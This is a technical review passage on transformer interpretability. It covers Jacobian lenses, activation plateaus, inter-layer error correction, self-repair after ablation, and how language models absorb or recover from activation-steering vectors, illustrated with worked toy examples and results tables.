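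The formula for the gain follows from the definitions, so it holds for any network. To test whether its factors correspond to recognizable properties of the information a model tracks, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables. They could control how long each variable persisted, how fast it rotated from token to token, and how often a key reversed its meaning. The lens ranked the variables by persistence as predicted in every training run. It also ranked them by rotation speed as predicted, except at the second layer in one run.

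The test of consistency across contexts was noisier. For a variable whose meaning reversed half the time, the predicted consistency was zero, but the transformers' was much higher. The researchers suggest that transformers may tend to extract information in a form that doesn't depend on context. They tested the theory only in toy models, so the three factors have not been measured in the language models people steer.

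### Objections to a local, averaged matrix

A Jacobian describes the effect of infinitesimal changes, while a steering vector's length is often a substantial fraction of the activation's, so the Jacobian misses neurons that only a larger addition would activate. The intervention results partly address this concern, because swaps are finite changes and doubling their strength increased the number of successes. But these results show only that some lens directions keep working at some larger strengths. Experiments on GPT-2 suggest that later layers may also absorb small changes nonlinearly.

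The review describes locality as an advantage for reading activations. A regression from middle activations to final ones also captures what the model usually computes later, so it may recover the answer instead of the intermediate step. The Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which leaves the network's nonlinear parts in their current state and so limits this later computation.

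The average Jacobian may also resemble none of the matrices that were averaged. In the toy model, the lens vector (1, 1) describes neither the contexts where the neuron is active nor those where it is inactive. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 individual Jacobians in each of four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The average's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, differed visibly from those of the individual matrices.

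*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) shows that an averaged Jacobian can preserve some concepts even when it predicts the output poorly. In Qwen3.6-27B, a Jacobian averaged across prompts and spanning 39 layers was nearly useless for predicting the model's output, matching the top token only 2% of the time. But on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it still carried the unstated concept "Italy" to the output. Wang and Reid explain that individual Jacobians differ in most directions over such a distance, so averaging cancels those directions and leaves only the few that the Jacobians share.

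The same study found that the method can fail at the boundary between two loops of the looped model Ouro-2.6B. "Italy" was present in the activations on both sides, but the averaged Jacobian did not map its representation before the boundary to the one after it. Wang and Reid attribute this to training that makes each loop end in a state close to output words, which the next loop re-encodes nonlinearly. A small averaged response therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost a concept.

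The average is also an imprecise guide for interventions. According to the review, a lens vector contains some error, so subtracting the vector removes only part of the concept. Subtracting a larger multiple to compensate also adds more error. The error matters less when a person reads the lens's output, because they can overlook a few stray words.

### Which positions carry the average

Pairs of positions contribute unequally to J. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) measured each pair's squared Jacobian norm in Qwen3-8B and found that a small minority of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of the strongest pairs had a target at or near the source, which suggests that the model is preparing the next few tokens. Others involved a few unusual positions that either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

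They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and scored how widely it showed the correct intermediate concepts across layers and positions.

| Pairs used | Concept score |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| All except same position | 15.0 |

Dropping the weakest pairs helped, so much of the full average seems to be noise for this purpose. In the last two rows, neither same-position effects alone nor effects on later tokens alone matched the full lens. The review emphasizes later tokens more, because in Claude the versions restricted to one position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The results may disagree because the models and scores differ.

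The concentration implies that the effect of a steering vector added at a single position could depend heavily on which position it is. Adding the vector at every position avoids having to find the influential ones. But Yan and colleagues tested only readouts, and a pair with a large Jacobian norm might not respond strongly to a particular vector.

They also argue that J approximates the best linear prediction of future final activations. By Stein's lemma, the two are equal if the activations are Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries much larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues find that the resulting bias grows with distance from the output, which would help explain why the lens fails in early layers.

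### Single tokens and the disputed workspace

The lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Some failed swaps, including those for numbers, may have the same cause if the model's direction for a concept differs from that of any single token.

Gurnee and colleagues built a partial remedy for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they compute a mean difference by averaging the activations at points where the word is about to appear and subtracting the average for other words. They then multiply by the inverse covariance, which reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Swapping Tchaikovsky's vector for Beethoven's made the model give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as German instead of Russian. The new vectors worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas ordinary lens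 vectors got much worse as words got longer. But the new vectors sometimes showed the answer too early, and their vocabulary has to be chosen in advance.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory about the brain, in which a limited store makes its contents available to many separate processes. The reviewer accepts a narrower claim, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, but takes no position on the analogy with the brain and doubts that all the structural details will hold in other models. Ostrow and colleagues are also agnostic about the workspace. Their simpler explanation for several of the findings is that averaging favors directions that persist across positions and mean the same thing in different contexts.

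This kind of selection cannot easily explain the two-step questions. The lens vector for "ant" is defined as the direction that makes the model say "ant", which does not require it to make the model say "6". The reviewer considers whether related words might share a direction, so that swapping France for another country also swaps Paris for another capital. If so, swapping the country and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from that concept. The evidence from Qwen is less clear, because the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts the reviewer examined.

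## How later layers absorb small changes in GPT-2

A Jacobian gives the slope of a network's response at one point. To measure the response farther from that point, researchers move an activation in small steps and record a later layer or the output at each step. Often the output barely changes for much of the way, then changes a great deal within a few steps. The flat stretch is called an activation plateau, and the steep stretch is its boundary. A steering vector that leaves an activation on its plateau would have little effect, even if its direction were well chosen.

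### Error correction and stable regions

The search for plateaus began with a theory about superposition. Features in superposition overlap, so each active feature slightly activates many others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress this interference to keep it from building up from layer to layer. A small random change resembles this interference, so the network should suppress that change too.

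In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's activation in an early layer of GPT-2 Small toward random points. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, equivalent to adding a perpendicular vector 0.84 times as long as the activation. When they started from an artificial activation with realistic statistics instead of a real one, the output changed from the first steps of the rotation.

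They also reported "sensitive directions", meaning that the model reacted sooner when an activation moved toward another real activation than toward a random point. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found the same, with the steepest change after 41 steps on average for real targets and 52 for random ones. This result has held up less well. Moving activation A toward activation B adds some of B but also subtracts some of A. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) avoided this subtraction by using the difference between two unrelated activations. The gap between real activations and random ones with the same covariance then nearly disappeared, and Heimersheim added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the finding.

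Plateaus also appeared in newer models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved between the activations of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models responded almost in proportion to the size of the move. The response curves grew steeper with more training and in larger models, as if the space were dividing into stable regions with sharp borders. In the smallest Qwen2 model, prompts ending in "was very" and "was in" lay in different regions, while "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line. The group saw similar results in several other model families but reported Gemma as an exception, although a 2026 study measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

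### The freezing test in GPT-2 Large

None of this work showed which part of the network causes the plateaus. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for it in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers.

They take two prompts that differ only in the last token and record both activations at that token early in the model. They then move from one activation to the other in small steps along an arc, changing the length evenly so that no intermediate point is unusually short. At each step they put the intermediate activation back into the model and record the result, x, further on. If A and B are the results for the two original prompts, the relative distance is

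d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

The measure d is 0 at A and 1 at B. A result that lies 2 units from A and 8 from B scores 0.2. A proportional response gives a nearly straight line, and a plateau gives flat ends with a steep middle. The measure misses some movement. A result 20 units from A and 80 from B also scores 0.2, so x could move away from both while d stays flat.

When Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded x at successive layers, each additional layer flattened the ends of the curve and steepened the middle. When they kept the recording at the last layer and made the change later in the model, the curve became gentler. The number of layers between the change and the recording mattered most, though early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones.

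For the freezing test, they held the output of every attention layer at its average over all the steps, then did the same with every MLP. Fixing the attention outputs hardly changed the curve, but fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateau completely.

A nearly straight line is unsurprising with the MLP outputs fixed, because most of what remains is the residual stream, which carries the intermediate activation forward unchanged. The attention result is more informative, because attention scores can also saturate and so could have produced plateaus, but the plateaus in this model did not require attention.

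Normalization does not seem necessary either. The curves were almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to use a linear operation in place of LayerNorm. Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed each MLP's Jacobian at every step. Its norm peaked at the boundary, where more neurons per unit of distance also switched between negative and positive output. The peak was narrower in deeper layers.

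GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and is small by current standards. The experiments compare chosen pairs of prompts, some with a plateau and some without, so they don't show how common plateaus are. The model without LayerNorm originally had it, and fine-tuning may have changed other parts of the model to do what LayerNorm did.

### How repeated layers turn a slope into a step

A toy model shows why depth matters. Let s be the position between two natural activations, with 0 at A and 1 at B. Each layer contains an MLP with three ReLU neurons, which adds

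−ReLU(s) + 1.5 · ReLU(s − 1/6) − 1.5 · ReLU(s − 5/6)

When s is below 1/6, only one neuron is active, and it adds −s, which cancels the change and leaves 0. When s is between 1/6 and 5/6, the layer's result is 1.5s − 0.25, which is 1.5 times as far from the midpoint of 1/2 as s was. When s is above 5/6, the result is always 1.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
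| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer, about 5 after four and about 26 after eight. Two thirds of the starting positions end up between A and B after one layer, but only 4% do after eight.

The same MLPs can strengthen or weaken a steering vector's effect. When the vector covers 0.30 of the distance to B, its direct effect is +0.30, but its effect through the MLPs is −0.30, which cancels it. When the vector covers 0.70 of the distance, the effect through the MLPs is +0.30, which completes the move to B.

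Plateaus in real models still slope slightly. *Chaos in reason* reports that very small random changes to a token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced changes in the middle layers almost exactly proportional to their size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. The changes grew in the first few layers and shrank in the last few. The slope on a plateau is therefore low compared with the slope at the boundary, and doubling a tiny vector still roughly doubles its small effect.

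### Do steering vectors meet these plateaus?

If they do, short vectors in random directions should have little effect, vectors toward a natural alternative should cross a boundary sooner, and behavior should change at a threshold strength. The GPT-2 experiments don't match steering exactly, because interpolation replaces A with B, whereas steering adds a vector to A without replacing it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested mean-difference directions for 33 concepts, including refusal, sentiment and various languages. They used six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the angle at which the change near the output crossed a set threshold. Then they asked whether a mixture of two concept directions had to turn the activation further than either direction alone.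 Their fit describes this with an exponent p. If both directions cross the threshold at angle α₁, an equal mixture crosses it at angle α, where

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁

With p = 2, the mixture crosses at the same angle as the pure directions, so the model is no more sensitive to them than to the mixture. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for concept directions and about 2.0 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired activations. Concept directions had similar values in the other five models, which is fairly convincing evidence that models are more sensitive to these directions than to their mixtures. The effect is small, however. At p = 2.3, the sine of the angle needs to be only about 5% larger for the mixture to cross than for a pure direction. The concept directions may be imprecise copies of the model's own features, which would lower p. In a toy network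 with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from them.

Rotations of 20° to 30° toward "female" or "poverty" at layer 2 of Gemma were enough to change the subject of its text. Adding a perpendicular vector produces those angles at relative strengths of 0.36 to 0.58.

Comparing vectors of equal length gives mixed support. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses vectors that make a model carry out a particular word task. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, a random vector had an effect of only 0.18, compared with 0.54 for the right one, but three other structured vectors reached 0.61 to 0.67. The Qwen model evidently dampens random directions but not structured ones,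 whether or not they are right for the task.

The most direct work on steering is *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026). They rotate an activation through a full circle and measure how quickly the activation a few layers later changes with the angle. It changes slowly in regions around natural activations, which they call basins, and faster in the regions between basins. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones generally share one basin. Along the direction from English to Chinese in Llama, the most likely next token was in English in one basin and in Chinese in the other.

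They then chose a steering strength for each token that placed the activation at the slowest point of the neighboring basin, and compared this with fixed strengths on 20,000 held-out English tokens. The rest of the outputs were tokens such as punctuation, which belong to no particular language.

| Choice of strength | Chinese output, Wikipedia | Chinese output, other web text | Non-Chinese output, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese output, other web text |
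|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean difference | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Set by the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The basins evidently carry information about the right dose, even without any tuning on outputs. But tuning a single number also achieved most of the improvement over the plain vector, and the basin method added only one to three points of Chinese output. In a separate demonstration on Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving just the first token of the response into a refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. The later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering, presumably because the model's input now included the start of its own refusal.

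Neither of these 2026 studies reports a freezing test. Finlayson and colleagues write that they also observed MLPs doing most of the correcting, but the published experiment that isolates the MLPs is still the one on GPT-2 Large.

The toy model is compatible with the refusal experiments, in which steering became much weaker when Cheng and colleagues removed the vector from the input to every MLP. If the MLPs were absorbing the vector, removing it from their input should have made steering stronger. But in the toy model, a full-strength vector has already moved the activation across the boundary, and the MLPs push it further in the same direction. At a strength too low to change the behavior, removing the vector from the MLPs' input should increase what is left of it. Nobody appears to have run this test at low strength.

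### Correction without a threshold

Newer models may also damp changes in another way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tends to point partly opposite to that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. To check that one layer was responding to the other, they scaled the earlier layer's contribution between zero and double its normal size, and the opposition rose and fell almost linearly with it.

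The correction applies only to some directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer's Jacobian gives its response to small changes along the directions in which the previous layer writes most strongly. Along many of these directions, a change of 1 produced a response of about −1, which cancels the change. Along others, the response was about +0.5, which makes the change about 50% larger.

GPT-2 shows no such opposition between layers, so this mechanism does not explain its plateaus. The mechanism would also produce a different response to α, because a proportional correction weakens a vector by the same fraction at every strength. This raises the strength needed but does not create a threshold. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may explain why some steering needs very large multiples of a feature's normal activity, but they did not test any steering vectors. Their measurements concern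 what the previous layer wrote, and a researcher's vector may point in directions that the next layer does not oppose.

### Thresholds in behavior and vectors that act smoothly

Behavior often changes abruptly with steering strength. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered with sparse autoencoder features and found that weak steering had hardly any effect. Near the critical strength, responses tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, and that strength varied so much between features that the researchers had to calibrate each one separately. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports less uniform results across five traits. Autonomy and deference increased steadily until the output collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths, then jumped to a new stable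 pattern. For the other two traits, steering only suppressed the usual behavior.

However, a jump in behavior is weak evidence for a plateau, because the final softmax can produce a jump by itself. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward personas, such as a psychopathic one, and asked it yes-or-no questions. Over a moderate range of steering strengths α, the log-odds of the persona's answer rose roughly linearly. If the log-odds start at −6 and rise by 3 for each unit of α, the probability of that answer is 0.2% at α = 0, 5% at 1, 50% at 2 and 95% at 3. The probability rises by about 5 percentage points in the first unit and 45 in the second, although the log-odds rise by the same amount in both.

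If later layers have plateaus, one reason the log-odds still follow a straight line may be depth. The plateau experiments mostly change an early layer, while steering usually changes a middle one, leaving fewer layers to sharpen the response. In Qwen2-1.5B, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother curve after the seventh layer than after the first, though it still had a clear jump.

Averaging can also hide thresholds. If ten prompts each jump at a different, evenly spaced steering strength, their average rises in ten small steps and looks almost linear. Bigelow and colleagues found that examples of the persona in the prompt add to the same log-odds as the vector, so different prompts should jump at different strengths. They also note that their model fits averages better than raw data. Plotting the log-odds for single prompts at closely spaced strengths would show whether the curve is still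 smooth without averaging. Repeating the runs with the MLP outputs held at their unsteered values would show whether the MLPs cause any steps that appear.

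## Self-repair after a component is removed or a vector added

Self-repair is a change in later components that partly offsets the removal of an earlier one. A plateau weakens any small change, whereas researchers have found later components that seem to respond to the removal of one particular component. If these later components also respond to added vectors, they could weaken a steering vector even when it is too strong for a plateau to absorb.

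### Heads that take over a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the name that appears only once (here "Mary") a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, by 3.56 on average. Three attention heads called name movers, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, perform most of the final step, which is to attend to the unrepeated name and copy it to the output. Two other heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

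The researchers removed a head by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Ablation means replacing a component's output with an average, with zero or with its output on other text. After the researchers ablated the name movers, several heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. They called these backup heads.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what L10H7 does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers "love", which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. It also produces self-repair as a by-product, because without the name movers the earlier layers predict the name less strongly, so the head lowers its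 logit less.

Each later head's share of the self-repair is the change in its contribution to the logit gap between the two names when the name movers are ablated, divided by the sum of these changes over all later heads. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads work differently, attending less to a name when the name movers have copied it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

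### Self-repair in a larger model and on ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and Wang's group had suspected that it caused the backups. McGrath's group ablated the model's attention layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's output with outputs from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then promoted the right answer more strongly, and late MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was nearly proportional to the loss, with a straight line explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32.

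Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text in several model families. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

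On average, the model partly compensated for the removal of many late heads, but the size of this self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Much of the MLPs' contribution to self-repair came from a few neurons that normally lower the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

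### Normalization as compensation

Some self-repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Let r be the final residual stream, w the unembedding row for a token (with the learned scales folded in) and S the number by which the last normalization divides, which is proportional to the length of r. The token's logit is L = w·r/S. Suppose that ablating a head changes the final stream by δ and that no later layer responds. Measured with the old divisor, the direct effect changes by ΔDE = w·δ/S. The new divisor is S′, so the new logit is

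L′ = w·(r + δ)/S′ = (S/S′)(L + ΔDE)

Subtracting L gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)L + (S/S′)ΔDE

If the stream gets shorter, S/S′ is above 1 and the first term raises a positive logit. To see why it usually gets shorter, write r = q + c, where c is the head's output and q is everything else. Then

‖r‖² = ‖q‖² + 2q·c + ‖c‖²

Setting c to zero shortens the stream unless c points strongly enough against the rest. The output of a head that promotes the right token usually points in a similar direction to that of other components, which makes q·c positive. For one Pythia-160M head, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, replacing its output with zero shortened the stream in 100% of cases. Replacing it with the mean did so in 98.75% of cases, and replacing it with output from other text did so in 90.66%.

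A small change in length can offset much of the effect of removing a head. If a logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the direct effect leaves 14.5, and multiplying by the ratio gives 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough because it depends on how they handle extreme values.

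Adding a large vector has the reverse effect. If the vector is at right angles to the final stream and c times as long, the stream's length grows by a factor of √(1 + c²), and normalization scales everything else down by that factor. In the table, before this scaling, the prompt favors token A over token B by 5 logits and the vector favors B over A by 5c logits.

| Relative strength c | Length of stream | Prompt's push toward A | Vector's push toward B, old divisor | Vector's push toward B, new divisor |
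|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ×1.02 | 4.9 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | ×1.41 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | ×3.16 | 1.6 | 15 | 4.7 |

The new divisor weakens the prompt's influence and makes the vector's effect level off. But all logits share the divisor, so the tokens tie at c = 1 with either one. The final normalization can therefore spread probability more evenly across tokens, but it cannot keep the prompt's preferred token ranked first. Likewise, the repair it produces after an ablation does not change which token ranks first. Normalizations inside the network can change the ranking, because they alter the input to later layers.

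### Ablation as a dose

An ablation tests only one alternative value of a component, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on only after a loss or responds in proportion to any change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore vary the size of the disturbance in steps in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

In one experiment, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in a single attribute. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, are responsible for over half of the margin. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removes 53% to 57% of the margin.

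Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a, setting the neuron to any value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. The next table applies the formula to two made-up pairs of statements.

| Neuron set to | Dose if a = 6 and a′ = 2 | Dose if a = 5 and a′ = 4.5 |
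|---|---|---|
| Its ordinary activation | +1 | +1 |
| Its activation on the partner | −1 | −1 |
| Its average over all statements, 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Zero | −2 | −19 |

Setting a neuron to zero can therefore remove a "true" signal and also insert a "false" signal stronger than the one the false statement itself produces. Replacing the neuron's value with its average, called mean ablation, is neutral for the first pair but pushes the second well past its natural range, which Ahmad and colleagues define as −1 to +1. In their data, mean ablation gave doses with magnitudes up to 5.1. Replacements drawn from other statements in a balanced set tend to land near +1 or −1, so about half change little and the other half reverse the signal.

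The researchers then measure what a later unit, such as a neuron, contributes at each dose. They replace the unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement at the matching dose and record how far the margin falls. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. Within the natural range, most contributions follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative γ opposes the core's signal and is called a counterweight. A unit with a positive γ passes the signal on and is called a relay. Of 81 later units linked to words about truth or falsity, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91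 depending on the model. Outside the natural range, most responses leveled off.

One counterweight neuron in Gemma contributes −2.1 logits in an ordinary run, summed over a true statement and its false partner, and +1.1 when the core's signal is reversed. In an ablation study, the neuron would appear to be compensating for the intervention, although it was already opposing the core beforehand.

A counterweight can also look inactive before the ablation. For example, a head with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0 in the ordinary run and 0.1 at a dose of 0, as if the ablation had switched it on. Intermediate doses distinguish it from a head that does switch on. The counterweight contributes 0.05 at a dose of ½, whereas the other head would contribute 0 until the dose fell below some threshold.

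### Which earlier results this explains

Ahmad and colleagues tested the account on the name-completion circuit. They used 300 pairs of sentences with the names exchanged, swapped the outputs of the two layer-9 name movers within each pair, and measured how ten later heads responded. Seven responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the change. L10H7 had a slope of −0.89, about seven times the size of the next largest. Five of the others were heads that Wang's group had labelled as backups. L11H10 responded nonlinearly, but its response became nearly linear when the researchers also controlled L10H7, whose output it reads.

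Heads also responded more strongly when their query weights aligned better with what the name movers write, but their key and value weights showed no such relation. This compensation probably works by changing where heads attend, unlike most of the refusal effect.

For L10H7, the account largely agrees with copy suppression, which already described this head as opposing the name in the ordinary run, but it also covers backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues extend it to the Hydra effect and to Rushing and Nanda's erasing neurons. For the Hydra effect, the nearly straight line at Chinchilla's layer 23 fits a fixed slope well. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found could come from ablations whose dose varies from token to token. Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat either experiment, so both explanations are untested.

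Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate, because a swap replaces a signal instead of deleting it, so it doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream's norm.

### What a defender of self-repair can answer

A fixed response to the loss of a component still counts as repair, because the output falls by less than the component's direct effect. A researcher who judges importance by ablation will therefore still underestimate the component's importance. The dose account explains this repair without requiring the model to have a mechanism for detecting damage.

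The account may also miss some repairs. A neuron's activation is a single number, so every replacement lies on the line through its two activations, but a head's output is a vector, and its average usually lies off the line through its two outputs. Ablating a name mover removes the difference between its outputs for "Mary" and "John", but also whatever those outputs share, such as a signal that some name has been copied. A backup head that responds to the absence of this signal would not react to a swap. This could explain why two of the ten heads, both labelled as backups, showed no measurable response. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with no slope in the ordinary run could still switch on under ablation.

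An activation can fall outside the "natural range" for one pair and still be normal for the neuron. In the made-up example, an activation of 4 lies outside the second pair's range, but it is the neuron's average and may be common on other statements. A large dose therefore means only that the ablation is strong compared with the contrast being studied.

The evidence comes from one true-or-false task and ten heads in GPT-2 Small. The researchers chose the 81 units for their link to truth words, so the ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about models in general. The extra doses lie between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might fit equally well. A fixed slope now explains most of the name-completion heads better than a switch does, but it is still unclear which better explains self-repair on ordinary text.

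### Ignoring an added vector and opposing it

If a researcher adds a vector of length 10 and the final state moves only 4 units along it, later layers must have written −6 in that direction. If they had ignored the vector, the final state would have moved the full 10 units, but the last normalization could still have left the vector with little effect on the output. Weak steering is therefore not evidence that later layers oppose the vector. The shift from a reasoning vector soon becomes nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers, but this isn't evidence of opposition either, because those vectors differ from the one that was added.

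A model that compensates for a removed component won't necessarily counteract an added vector. McGrath and colleagues use toy models to distinguish erasure from true self-repair. A component that erases 70% of what it reads offsets 70% of either a removal or an addition. A backup that supplies a signal only when that signal is missing offsets the removal but not the addition.

Patrawala and colleagues found direct evidence that layers oppose some added vectors. When they doubled a layer's contribution, which amounts to adding a vector, the next layer's output opposed the addition. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output shifted to support the missing direction, mostly in early layers. Training produces this correction, which was absent in OLMo 7B after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. The correction begins to weaken once a contribution exceeds twice its normal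 size, which would allow a strong enough vector to persist past the next layer. The team proposes steering along directions that the next layer does not correct, but has not tested this.

Rushing and Nanda multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the residual stream that the same head reads. For one head in GPT-2 Medium, this reduced the head's direct effect in proportion to the amount added. Other heads strengthened their output, so heads do not always counteract an added copy of their own output.

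The largest doses in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment come closest to steering, because they push the core further toward the wrong answer than the partner statement does. In Gemma, each additional full swap at first lowered the margin on true statements by 2.85 logits, but the last one lowered it by only 0.54. Final normalization explains little of this weakening, since it shrank the logits by only about 7% at the strongest dose. In Llama, each additional swap lowered the margin by between 2.1 and 2.7 logits.

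They also blocked an opposing component, the single counterweight neuron described above. With Gemma's core signal fully reversed, the margin on true statements was 1.55, and it fell to 1.08 when they overrode the neuron's response. The neuron had restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones.

In all three studies, the added signal came from the model's own components. The closest case for an ordinary steering vector is the Gemma head that writes against a refusal vector, but the head's weights alone may explain this. A direct test would be to add a mean-difference vector, measure the shift along it at every later layer, and then hold the opposing neurons at their unsteered values to see whether steering gets stronger.

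### Recovery through generated text

A model can also return to its topic over the course of a response, because its own earlier text is part of its input. If steering does not continue through the response, however, the return might simply mean that the vector's influence has faded. *Steering Awareness* (2025), for example, adds a concept vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way up the model. The vector can then affect later tokens only through attention or the text already written.

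*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* adds the vector at every generated token. The researchers gave five models 38 requests for explanations while steering with sparse autoencoder features unrelated to the request. Another language model split each response wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100. At the steering strengths the researchers chose, first attempts averaged about 30, compared with about 90 without steering.

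In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was active. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. Such restarts appeared in 7.4% of this model's 4,877 steered responses, and 3.8% of responses both restarted and improved. In the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, fewer than 1% did both. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered responses. Difference vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6% in the 70B model, so recovery also occurs with vectors that are not sparse autoencoder features.

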